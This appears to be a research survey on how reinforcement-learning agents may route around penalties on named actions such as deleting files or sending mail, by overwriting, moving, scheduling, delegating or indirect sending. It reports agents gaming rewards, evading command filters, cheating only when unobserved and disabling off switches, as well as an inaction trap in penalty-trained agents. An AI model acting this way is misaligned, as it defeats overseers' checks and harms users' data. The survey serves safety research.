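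Even there, entries were mostly added to the list after the habits appeared. Replies that opened with "Okay" increased as fast as in the run without penalties until an entry explicitly covered that opening. Some habits persisted at low rates, so the list tended to grow. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, the model trained in the new run exploited it too, mostly in different ways. Their entries were also broader than tool names because they described behavior in words for a judge to interpret.

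*Lean4AgenticRL* developed its list of penalized commands in a similar way. Another part of its reward gave the agent credit for repeated attempts to fix a problem, which the agent could fake by repeatedly running the same test. The added checks largely prevented the most common tricks.

A list of penalized actions therefore helps with the substitutes that developers have already seen. In a training container, they can wait for the next one to appear. After release, a substitute that never came up in training carries no penalty and can destroy real files.

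*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an alternative to penalizing a list of named actions. The training program applied the same flat penalty whenever it detected that the model had cheated, and the model's real performance recovered and kept improving. However, this method needs access to the true result, or to whether the model cheated, and a name-based penalty was meant to work without that information.

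### Whether the agent learns what the penalty is for

Armstrong proposed treating the patches as examples to generalize from. From the bans on breaking white vases and blue vases, the robot should infer that it shouldn't break any vases. He hoped for much wider inferences too, such as an AI working out from rules against vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings that it must not imprison small children. He left open whether this could succeed, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. He may since have dropped the idea. A commenter whom the next commenter takes to be Armstrong calls it an old post that he no longer really agrees with.

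It is more plausible that a penalty on one action will discourage its equivalents in a language model than in a cleaning robot. A language model was trained on many complaints about lost files and has learned some of what deleting, wiping and overwriting have in common. One commenter compares it to a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase, and who doesn't conclude that he may break the blue ones. If training makes the model less likely to delete files through a general notion of destroying data, it also makes the model less likely to empty them, and the model may never start substituting one action for the other.

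Another commenter argues that this is likely because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". A third points out that this argument fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one.

Under a name-based penalty, the unwanted rule, "calling delete loses 5 points", has the further advantage of being correct as well as short. The broader rule, "destroying data loses points", is false, because an agent that empties the file earns 9.8. Armstrong's patches are messages about what people want, and the robot can extend them without contradiction. But with a reward function, the agent receives a reward that contradicts the broader rule every time it tries a substitute.

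Generalisation can therefore protect the file if it makes substitutes so rare that the agent hardly ever discovers that they earn more reward. This protection is more likely to last when training is short and when the penalized examples are varied enough that the broad rule fits them better than a list of names does. Penalizing several different ways of losing data gives the agent better evidence of the purpose than penalizing a single tool. To check whether the agent has learned the purpose, the designer can leave one destructive route off the list and count how often the agent uses it at several points in training. If its use first falls and then rises, the agent generalised at the start and later learned from the reward to use the unlisted route.

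### Substitutes the agent never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the agent does. If the agent never empties the file, it never earns the 9.8 points for doing so, and it chooses between deleting and asking. In that case the name-based penalty works well. With λ = 5, the agent asks in about 82% of episodes, up from about 3%.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used a small artificial world to study how rare a substitute has to be for this to happen. They trained tiny language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. They edited the models' original training data to control how often a model would try the hammer after two failures with the key, and then applied a form of GRPO.

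When the switch appeared in the data in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead reduced the models' small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. A run's chance of learning the switch rose with the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt used the new tool and won. The chance was one in ten with about 10 such groups, one in two with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80.

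The count makes it possible to put rough figures on substitution. Each of Tu and Tu's runs generated 12,000 episodes in groups of eight, which makes 1,500 groups. Suppose that every task offered a chance to empty a file instead of deleting it:

| Share of attempts that empty the file at first | Expected groups containing such an attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 116 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

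Going by the puzzle world results, training would very probably pick up the first habit, would have about a one in ten chance of picking up the second, and would rarely find the third. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues warn that the threshold of 35 is specific to their puzzle world and training recipe. Their largest model had only 85 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so at most the orders of magnitude carry over.

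Several things weaken the protection that rarity gives. Overwriting a file is routine in programming, so a coding agent is unlikely to start out doing it in only 1 in 10,000 attempts. The penalty also makes the agent explore. Suppose the agent deletes the file in 90% of attempts and empties it in 1%, and the penalty then eliminates deletion. If the remaining actions share the freed probability in proportion to their existing rates, emptying rises to 10% before the agent has been rewarded for it.

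More training also helps agents learn to switch. In the puzzle world, 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times as much training learned a switch that no run had learned before. Switching also spread from one kind of obstacle to others. Most runs learned to switch tools on all nine kinds or on none, and in one run the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on an obstacle where the model had never tried the alternative during training. If substitution spreads in the same way, an agent that learns to get around a penalty on deleting files might also get around one on deleting database records, without having practised it.

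The objection from exploration is therefore strongest for unusual substitutes in short training runs, and weak for common ones.

### When substitutes are expensive

A partial list also works if the actions it leaves out are slow or unreliable enough. In the disk-quota example, asking the owner would become the better choice if emptying the file took more than 36 calls. The same would happen if emptying freed the space in fewer than 66% of attempts, because it would then be worth less than 6.4, and the penalty on deletion would push the agent toward asking. A designer can sometimes arrange this by withholding general-purpose tools, so that the only remaining ways to destroy a file are slow or unreliable.

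The designer can also increase the reward for the safe route. Even if the owner always agreed and compression always saved enough space, asking would be worth only 9.4, compared with 9.8 for emptying. In the original example, a bonus for consulting the owner would have to exceed 3.4 points to make up the difference. Li and Shi recommend pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant action and checking that the target is hard to game. Their penalty cut destructive actions to a sixth of the level under outcome-only training, so partial coverage can be worth having. A credit needs the same care as a penalty, since a bonus for asking also rewards the agent for asking when there is nothing to discuss.

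A shift from penalized actions to similar unpenalized ones may explain a small pattern in *My FAULT* (2026). The agents lost reward for invalid actions, but this penalty did not cover valid actions that achieved nothing. These empty actions rose from 2.6% to 3.8% of steps under one training method and from 2.6% to 4.8% under another. Each figure comes from a single run, and nobody tested whether the penalty caused the increase.

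### Penalties and blocks

The software could refuse to carry out a delete call instead of deducting points for it. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that when something changes an agent's chosen action before it takes effect, what the agent learns depends on its learning algorithm.

Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will take the best available action afterwards. Langlois and Everitt proved that it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, so it has no incentive to get around the intervention. The same holds for what they call Virtual Sarsa, a version of the Sarsa algorithm that bases its estimates on the action the agent would have chosen next. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually took place next, and it learns to avoid situations in which interventions will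 reduce its reward. Evolution strategies, which try out variants of a whole policy and favour those that score best, adapt in every way that increases reward.

One experiment gave the agent a choice between a simulated task and a real one. The agent could complete either task honestly or exploit it for an extra point, and the real task was worth two points more than the simulation. When the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the task there, the supervisor aborted the episode with a 3-point penalty. Two further tests used small grid worlds, one where the agent could disable an off switch that might stop it and one where it could drink whisky that made its later movements erratic.

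| Algorithm | Choice of task | Cheats in the simulation? | Cheats on the real task? | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Yes | Tries, and the supervisor stops it | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Yes | Tries, and the supervisor stops it | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Yes | Would try | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | No | Yes, successfully | Yes | No |

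In the first experiment, each algorithm produced the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which was to behave well in the simulation and cheat outside it. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored all interventions, including harmful ones.

Switching between the four algorithms does not make an agent ignore a penalty, because the penalty is part of the reward and all four learn from the reward. An agent that responds to the task reward will also respond to the penalty. A block, however, can in principle leave the agent's preferences unchanged. An agent that ignores the block keeps choosing deletion and the software keeps refusing, so the file survives but the task fails.

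This advantage requires the learning algorithm to receive the action that took place instead of the one the agent chose. If it receives the chosen action, the refusal becomes part of the environment's behaviour, and Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning then adapts to it as well. Their proof also requires every action to take place repeatedly in every state, so it doesn't cover a block that stops every deletion.

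Agents built on language models are normally adaptive. The model receives an error message when a call is refused, and training adjusts the probability of the call it wrote, so the block is visible to the learner. Langlois and Everitt did not test language models, but they cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions.

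In the disk-quota example, an agent that tries to delete the file, is refused and then empties it uses three calls and earns 9.7. Emptying the file straight away earns 9.8, so training favours skipping the refused call. Blocking the delete tool guarantees that this tool destroys nothing, which no penalty can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from emptying the file. If the software instead refuses any change that would make the owner's only copy unreadable, deleting and emptying both fail, and of the three options only asking still earns a reward.

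## Forms of substitution for deleting and sending

So far, this report has used emptying a file as almost its only example of a substitute. An agent can also move a file to a place where it will disappear, schedule its deletion, or start a script that deletes it, and it can get a message to a recipient without calling the send tool. Each method leaves different evidence. A state comparison, which checks the environment's contents before and after an episode or a single step, easily catches some of them. Others leave a final state that looks clean, or spread the harm over several steps, so there is no obvious call to penalize.

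### Overwriting and truncating

Overwriting a file replaces its content but keeps its name. Truncating it cuts off some or all of the content. Either action appears in the log as a call to the file-editing tool. The agent also uses that tool for most of its legitimate work, so a designer has good reason to leave it off list F.

Losses of this kind often occur in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, in which harmful writes slightly outnumbered deletions. Agents cut files to zero bytes, replaced source code with placeholder stubs, and replaced real data with generated data. These reports illustrate the effect, but most give no sign that the agent was avoiding anything.

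An overwrite can be harder to reverse than the deletion it replaces. Suppose the delete tool moves files to a recycle bin, where the owner can recover them for a few weeks. Overwriting a file leaves it in its folder, so the old content doesn't go to the bin. That content survives only in a backup or version history, until that copy expires. In this case, a penalty on deleting leaves the owner worse off than no penalty, because it steers the agent from a loss people can reverse to one they often can't.

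Checking that a file still exists doesn't show whether its contents survive. Checking its size catches an empty file but misses one full of filler. Comparing the content catches both, but also flags every legitimate edit. For example, an agent might correct a spelling mistake in a 40-page report in one episode, replace the report with a two-page summary in another, and fill the file with placeholder text in a third. The content changes each time, but the episodes differ in how much of the old text people can still read anywhere on the system. Nearly all of it remains after the spelling correction, perhaps a twentieth after the summary, and none after the placeholder text. Even if the user asked for the summary, the agent has probably made a mistake by replacing the report, because people who want a summary usually want to keep the original too.

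A file can also lose its content without anyone editing it. When an agent gives one file a name that another file already has, the renamed file can replace the other one. The log shows a rename and lists the lost file only as the destination. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that empties file x and writes new text into it, deletes file y, and then renames x to y. The old contents of both files are gone, and a comparison by filename at the end lists one deletion and one edit.

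### Moving

A move leaves the content intact and changes only its location, so the destination's rules decide whether anyone loses anything.

Over a week, moving a file to a temporary directory that the computer wipes whenever it restarts can be functionally equivalent to deleting it. Moving the file to a quarantine folder that keeps everything for 30 days before erasing it is a safeguard. Suppose an agent moves someone's only copy of a contract on Monday. Apart from the folder's name, the log entry is the same for both destinations, and the contract is equally readable in both for the rest of the day. The computer restarts on Wednesday night. When the owner looks for the contract on Friday, it is still there if the agent moved it to quarantine, but gone if the agent moved it to the temporary directory.

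The 30-day period protects only an owner who notices the loss in time, as with an archive that erases old email. Zhong and colleagues found reports of users discovering a loss well after it happened. A quarantine folder works if the owner knows the file was moved and where to find it, and has permission to restore it.

A directory wiped at restart has no fixed retention period. A laptop may restart every night, while a server may run for months and keep the file longer than the quarantine folder would. The designer should go by the shortest time the destination guarantees, which here is zero. Similarly, when an organisation relies on a saved copy to treat an action as restorable, Waghmare and Sufi require it to declare what it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps it. They did not test what happens when the retention period runs out.

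In the disk-quota example, the task reward may even favour the worse destination. Moving the large file helps only if its new location doesn't count toward the quota. If the quarantine folder is on the same disk and the temporary directory isn't, the agent earns the 10 points only by making the unsafe move to the temporary directory.

A state comparison at the end of the episode shows no loss, because the contract's full text is still present in its new location. The problem is even harder to notice during training, because the developer usually discards the container before it restarts. To catch the delayed loss, the designer has to look up the retention rule of the folder that now holds the text, or restart the container before computing the reward.

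### Scheduling

In a scheduled removal, the agent sets up a job to delete the file later. The log shows a call to a scheduler, and the file is still in place when the episode ends. *Cordon* (2026), which describes a way to hold back agents' side effects until software has checked them, treats a side effect as occurring when it becomes durable or visible from outside. This can happen long after the call, and a penalty computed between the call and the deletion cannot include the deletion.

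Test environments commonly check an agent's work only once, at the end. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a practice environment for business tasks in which software collects the side effects and examines the final state after the interaction ends. The benchmark in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compares the final database with a correct one after a termination signal. Such checks can find a wrongly changed record, but they would miss a deletion scheduled to run after the check.

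A check of the final state will miss the pending deletion job if it covers only files, but will show a new entry if it also covers the scheduler's list. It is harder to tell from that entry how much damage the job will do. Removing everything older than a week is harmless in a folder of temporary files but very damaging in a folder of contracts, and the folder's contents may change before the job runs.

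Until the scheduled job runs, anyone who finds it can cancel it and nothing is lost. If the agent also tells the owner about the job, the owner has time to cancel it, and a removal scheduled for next month is about as safe as using the quarantine folder.

Delay also limits what the agent can gain. In the disk-quota example, a removal scheduled for midnight has freed no space by the time the tests run, so the attempt fails and scores −0.1 for its one call, while emptying the file scores 9.8. An effect delayed long enough to escape the penalty usually misses the task reward too. Training can therefore favour scheduling only where setting up the later action counts as success, for instance when the tests check for a cleanup policy or a message in the outbox. An agent asked to notify a client could queue the email for 9 a.m. the next day and pass a test that accepts queued messages, without ever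 calling the penalized send tool.

### Delegation

An agent can also cause the loss indirectly, by running a script or starting another agent that takes the destructive step. The log then records that the agent ran the script or started the other agent, but the destructive step may not produce its own tool call. Zhong and colleagues describe a request to run a project's setup script. The request looks routine, but a user who approves it approves whatever code the script contains.

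A case from September 2026 shows how much can happen inside one such call. It was an accident, and none of the press accounts mentions a penalty the agent could have been avoiding. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent had instructions to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, and the other involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

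Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* reports that the agent found the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place and wrote its own script to remove the old copy. The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the agent's safeguard was meant to keep the script from following symbolic links, but a junction is a different kind of link. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* instead reports that the safeguard covered the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them.

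The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the mirror and the other 48,218 to the live project. The script also erased most of the project's local version history in Git. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could no longer recover their contents, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The script had finished by the time the agent wrote that it had broken something. The figures come from the developer's Reddit post, since deleted, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

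The case shows only that the name of the outer action reveals little about what the action does. The list of tool calls would have shown the agent running a cleanup script on a test copy, which was part of the job, and the entry would have been the same if the script had deleted only the 7,332 files. *Cordon* makes the general point that a monitor cannot reliably decide whether to allow a side effect if a harmful history and a harmless one look identical to it. The script's own log was better evidence, because it counted 55,550 deletions in a mirror of 7,332 files, and comparing the live project before and after the call would have revealed the damage at once.

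Another accident involved a second agent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to clean up other agents' temporary files. Claude started a copy of itself to review the script's safety. The copy ran a test that included the user's home directory among the targets the script should refuse, and the test correctly identified it as dangerous. The test's cleanup step then reused the same variable name and deleted the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from version histories and session logs. The outer action here was a safety review, which would look harmless in a log.

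When an agent delegates deletion to a script, the script's speed makes recovery harder. A person has some chance to interrupt an agent that deletes files one call at a time, but no chance to interrupt a script that removes more than 500 files a second.

Delegation also makes it hard to decide which step to penalize. Suppose that at step 3 the agent writes a cleanup script, at step 5 it changes the configuration value that sets which folder the script cleans, and at step 9 it runs the script. Each step looks harmless alone. *Cordon* has a category for side effects like this, where the evidence needed to judge them is spread across several earlier events. If the designer deducts points at step 9, the agent may learn to avoid running scripts. A penalty at step 5 would be more accurate, but it requires tracing the lost files back to the configuration change. The agent may also hand the work to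 another agent whose calls appear in a separate log, which the theory of impact penalties treats as a problem of subagents.

### Indirect sending

For messages, two actions are functionally equivalent if the same people receive the same content within the chosen horizon, whichever program delivers it.

A shared document is the simplest case. If a client can already open a document, text that the agent writes into it can reach the client without an email. The log records an edit, and the document's permissions may not have changed in weeks. The agent or the owner can still remove the text before it leaks if nobody has opened the document since the edit and the service hasn't sent a notice containing the new text. A check for disclosure has to consider both the document's content and who can read it. Checking only the content misses an agent that writes private notes and later shares the whole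 folder.

Editing a calendar event can send invitations to its attendees. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and checks for changes the user did not authorize. In one example, the user asks the agent to move an April 22 review to 11am, and the event includes external partners. The benchmark counts it as a violation if the partners receive unsolicited invitations to the new time. The final calendar shows the review at 11am whether or not the invitations went out, so the benchmark examines each change the agent made and records whether it reached anyone outside the workspace. The benchmark measures overreach on ordinary requests, with no penalty on sending, but an agent that used an invitation to avoid a penalty on the send tool would leave the same final calendar.

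Researchers disagree on how to classify such an edit. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, list moving an event among the ordinary changes that someone can correct later. Waghmare and Sufi judge a change that incidentally sends notifications by whether the change itself is reversible. A send penalty based on either convention would miss the invitation to the partners. Counting every notification as a message would be too broad, because it would penalize nearly all edits to shared calendars. A workable compromise is to check whether anyone learned something that the user had not agreed to tell them.

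An automatic rule combines scheduling with delegation. If the agent creates a rule that forwards incoming mail to an outside address, the log records a change of settings, and the mail server forwards each matching message when it arrives, perhaps weeks later. Removing the rule stops further forwarding but cannot recall messages already forwarded. The designer can find the new rule by comparing the mailbox's settings before and after the agent acts. In a training container, the designer can also deliver a sample message and see where it goes.

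Reading a web page can also send information, because the request tells an outside server what the agent asked for. Waghmare and Sufi examined recorded runs in which agents had followed instructions planted by an attacker, and in 29 of them they could link the attack to a particular action. A gate that required approval only for writes would have covered 18 of these actions. Covering the other 11 required treating web retrieval as a possible disclosure once the agent had read data, which added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The attacks all targeted a single model, and the agents weren't trying to avoid a penalty, but the results show that a list of tools with "send" in their names would miss some of the ways information gets out. *L3M* also restricts web requests, letting the agent fetch pages only from named hosts on the grounds that a fetch can't be undone.

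Training on tool names may transfer badly to these other channels. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask the user before deleting or sending. A model that never saw labels describing each tool's effect learned to associate asking with the tool names, and lost much of the habit with unfamiliar tools. Their models learned from examples of good behavior instead of penalties, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effects of a name-based penalty.

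### Why sending is harder to undo than deleting

Deletion removes something, so comparing the environment before and after shows what is missing. Sending an email only adds an entry to the sent folder. Kovalenko and Redchych still class it as destructive because the recipients have read the email. The important change is in what people know, which comparing files cannot measure.

For the same reason, a backup can restore a deleted file but can't undo sending a message. Restoring yesterday's copy of a mailbox removes today's messages from the sent folder, but the recipients still have them. *ACRFence* (2026) identifies this as a form of the "output commit problem", a long-known difficulty in restoring computers to an earlier state after they have communicated with the outside world. Zhong and colleagues built a file system for agents that accounts for this difference. It holds back changes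 to files so that the user can review and reverse them later, but it asks the user before the agent reads anything sensitive, since a leaked credential "cannot be unread".

Restoring an earlier state can make matters worse, because an agent that returns to a point before it sent a message has no record of sending it and may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns that requests generated after a restore can duplicate irreversible effects. *ACRFence* found that language models produce different tool calls after a restore, so filters that look for duplicates may not help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites demonstrations of restored agents paying twice and forwarding mail without authorization.

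A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the leak of a list of salaries. If a password leaks, its owner can change it so that the leaked one no longer works.

Sending is in one respect easier to monitor than deleting. Almost any program on the computer can erase a file's content, but a message has to leave through some connection to the outside, and a simulated mail server or network can record everything that passes through it. The designer has to record each message as it is sent, because the final state may not show who received what.

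### The forms compared

The table covers cases where the file has no other copy and the recipient was not supposed to see the message. "Final state" means the state of the environment when the episode ends.

| Form | Same loss as the flagged action? | Visible in the final state? | Attributable to one step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting or truncating | Yes, for whatever content disappears | Yes, if the check compares content as well as names | Usually |
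| Moving to a directory wiped at restart | Yes, after the next restart | Only as a new location | Yes, if the designer knows the wiping rule |
| Moving to quarantine for 30 days | No, if the owner retrieves the file in time | Only as a new location | Yes |
| Scheduling a removal | Yes, once the job runs | Only as a pending job | Usually, to the call that created the job |
| Delegating to a script or another agent | Yes, and often on a larger scale | Yes, if the script finishes before the check | Often not, because preparing and starting it can be separate steps |
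| Writing in a shared document | Yes, once the recipient reads it | The text is, but not who has read it | Not if writing and sharing were separate steps |
| Sending through a calendar invitation | Yes, for the content it carries | The event is, but the notification may not be | Usually |
| Forwarding through an automatic rule | Yes, once a matching message arrives | The rule is, but not the messages it forwards later | Yes, to the call that created the rule |

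## What experiments and incident reports show

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of substitution, which would penalize the delete tool during training and record every way the agent destroys files afterwards. Li and Shi penalized destructive commands in training, but their results probably count only the commands their rules cover. Other studies cover deployed agents whose commands had to pass a filter, or models that exploited gaps in scoring when no action carried a penalty. These studies make several steps of the argument more plausible, but none measures how often penalizing an action by name leads agents to substitute an equivalent one.

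### A sixfold fall in violations

Li and Shi's *RLVP* (July 2026) is motivated by agents that make phone calls and have to keep to business hours, pass identity checks and stop calling someone who never answers. Controlled experiments on live calls were impractical, so Li and Shi tested their penalties on other tasks, such as system administration, theorem proving, customer service and software repair.

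In one set of file-handling tasks, the agent could list a directory, read, write and delete files, run tests and submit its work. The rule engine deducted points if the agent overwrote a file it had never read or submitted a change it had not tested. These rules are better than a list of tool names because they depend on what the agent did earlier, but they still don't protect the file. An agent can read a document and then overwrite it with nothing without breaking any rule. Under the penalties in the disk-quota example, the extra read lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points.

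The main result on harm comes from TerminalBench, a collection of command-line tasks. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, five times with the penalties and five times on the outcome alone. The penalized agents averaged 0.66 violations per episode, and the others averaged 3.71. Task success was close to zero in both conditions.

Whether these results tell us anything about substitution depends on how violations were counted. In the customer-service experiment, the same rule set the penalty and identified violations. Li and Shi treat that rule as perfectly accurate and measure other detectors against it. The terminal experiment seems to have worked the same way, counting a command as a violation if it broke one of the engine's rules. If so, the sixfold fall does not rule out substitution, because an agent that switched to a way of destroying files that the rules did not cover would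 lower the count as much as an agent that left the files alone. In the disk-quota example, delete calls likewise almost disappear while nearly as many files are lost.

A further problem is that these agents hardly ever earned the task reward, so they had little reason to look for another way to get it. Even a careful comparison of the files might therefore have found no substitution, which would be little evidence of how an agent able to complete the task would behave. Li and Shi name testing a more capable model as an important next step.

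Li and Shi's software-repair experiment has the same limitation. An 8-billion-parameter model fixed essentially no bugs under either reward. When the reward included penalties and credits, the model ran several times as many tests and less often repeated failed commands or made untested edits. Because the credits rewarded running tests, Li and Shi treat the fall in penalized behavior as the stronger evidence. It shows that penalties can reduce the actions they target even when every attempt fails.

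Li and Shi work partly at a company, and they disclose that a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, did the planning, coding, experiments and writing while they directed and reviewed it by voice. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though they also report results that went against them. A single pilot run suggested that a related method made training 2.4 times as fast, but the effect reversed when they repeated the run with the same configuration. They then reported only results from five runs per condition.

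### The inaction trap

A violation count can also fall because the agent learns to do nothing, since that is the easiest way to avoid penalties. This is called the inaction trap.

Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model on proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. They used five different reward signals, with three runs for each. When the only signal was a deduction for proof steps that caused an error, the success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, since an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding a credit for good steps fully fixed the problem in one run, but the other two still collapsed. None of the runs with the three penalty-free signals collapsed.

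An agent handling customer service for a simulated airline behaved similarly. Under general rules such as "confirm before calling", which had little to do with what earned the reward, it stopped making the risky calls within a handful of training rounds. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures did less harm, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, which a correct change requires anyway. With more specific rules, such as one against changing the cheapest class of ticket, the best rounds nearly matched training on the outcome alone, but no set of rules beat that training on average.

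From these experiments Li and Shi draw four design rules:

- Penalize only what a program can verify, and only behavior that does not itself decide whether the task succeeds.
- Keep the reward for the outcome alongside the penalty.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
- Make sure the agent sometimes takes the compliant action, and that neither the penalty nor the credit is easy to game.

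Reward can reinforce the compliant action only if the agent takes it at least occasionally. In one file-protection task, the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before it could write to a protected file. Otherwise the write reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt, so reward could not reinforce that step. A single scripted demonstration led to success on every new task.

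Li and Shi's results leave open how two of these rules affect substitution. Keeping the outcome reward gives the agent a reason to finish the task, which gets it out of the inaction trap, but it also preserves the incentive to substitute.

Li and Shi require the target to be a concrete, verifiable action instead of a proxy. This leaves a gap, because a delete call is concrete and easy to verify but is still a proxy for the loss of content.

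In one of their smaller experiments, on file-handling tasks, they replaced the handwritten rules with three general ones based on error codes and on whether a tool observes, changes, verifies or ends something. Training was almost as efficient as before. This approach might help in part, because a penalty on the whole category of changing tools would cover both writing and deleting, so switching between them would no longer help the agent. But the penalty would also apply to nearly every useful edit, which would again push the agent toward inaction.

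### Replacing the rules with a judge

A language model that reads the whole episode might notice losses that a fixed list misses, including those caused by substitute actions. Li and Shi tried using the agent's own model this way, but the attempt failed because the model raised false alarms.

In the customer-service experiment, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and three runs per condition, agents trained with the fixed rule committed 0.38 violations per episode, while those trained with the model as judge committed 0.94. Agents trained with a frozen copy of the judge committed 0.93, so changes in the judge during training did not cause the higher rate. Results under the fixed rule varied widely between runs. Task success averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what three runs give if one succeeds completely and two fail.

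The judge could also barely detect violations of rules that require keeping track of earlier steps. Even when given the rules, it could not determine whether the agent had read a file before overwriting it, and a larger judge did no better. This failure matters because overwriting is the most common way around a penalty on deletion.

The judge was more useful for reviewing finished attempts than for training. In the airline setting, some attempts failed without breaking any rule, and the judge was much better than the rules at predicting failure in such attempts. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.63, against 0.23 for the rules. A judge like this could help a developer choose which logs to read. When Li and Shi used the same judgments as the reward, training made no progress and ended at 0.00, while training on the outcome alone reached 0.50.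 The training result may not hold for stronger judges, since the judge model in Baldo and colleagues' experiments did improve training.

### 290 reports from real use

Zhong and colleagues studied incidents that happened outside training. Their study covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, excluding duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of these reports, 205 were issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws.

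The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which somebody demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They first studied 100 reports by hand and defined categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels by hand while refining the definitions.

Among the incidents and exploits where the type of operation was clear, 44% involved harmful writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. A penalty on deletion alone would have missed the largest group. Agents write files far more often than they delete them, so these percentages don't show that writing is riskier. Public reports also depend on somebody noticing the loss. Users noticed at once in 83% of the cases where the study could tell, but an overwritten file is easier to overlook than a missing folder, so the true share of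 harmful writes could be higher.

Of the cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data, and another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair.

The reports closest to substitution involve filters. The software around an agent often checks each command against a list of patterns before running it and blocks those that look dangerous. Zhong and colleagues attribute 52 reports at least partly to filters that checked a command's text rather than its effect. Some of these filters blocked one way of deleting a file but allowed others. Others allowed a harmless-looking command that could be destructive when given particular arguments. Only the first kind of failure resembles substitution, and the total of 52 combines both kinds.

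In a larger group of 77 reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools did not apply to the command line. An agent that was denied permission to delete a file with the built-in tool could still delete it with a single command-line call.

These reports are strong evidence that real computers offer unlisted ways to cause the same loss. They also make it more plausible that agents will try such ways during training, since some deployed agents did so after an action was refused. They are much weaker evidence about what a penalty teaches, because an agent can respond to a refusal within the same task, whereas a penalty only changes the model afterwards. The counts also include the weaknesses, where somebody found a gap but showed no harm.

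Most of the reports show no sign of evasion. In 130 of them, the model chose the wrong action. Agents deleted files they had been asked to archive, and one wiped a drive because of a misplaced quotation mark. These count as accidents under the tests that separate evasion from accidents, and a penalty on the right outcome might have discouraged some of them.

### How often models exploit gaps in scoring

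The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in May 2026, is the best source for actual rates. It tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Each task had an honest solution, and the instructions did not mention monitoring. One program recomputed the right answer outside the agent's reach, and another searched the log for signs of cheating. A run could therefore count as both correct and exploitative, which a violation count alone can't show.

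Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and original training data as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, exploited gaps in 0.6% of cases. Their confidence intervals don't overlap. But the two models' later training differed in more than the amount of reinforcement learning, so the difference in rates can't be attributed to that alone. All 13 models were released by November 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models.

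One of the exploits occurred in a task that required R1-Zero to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the checking script, found that it only confirmed that a model file existed, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. This closely resembles the way an agent gets around a name-based penalty, because the script checked for a file with the right name much as the penalty checks for a call with the right name.

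Exploits became more common when the honest route got longer. On harder versions of the tasks, a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, while the available shortcuts stayed the same. The exploit rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, which is too small an increase to separate from chance by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models. In the disk-quota example, asking the owner takes six calls and emptying the file takes two. The benchmark suggests that a gap like this affects what real models do, and that shortening the safe route may reduce substitution.

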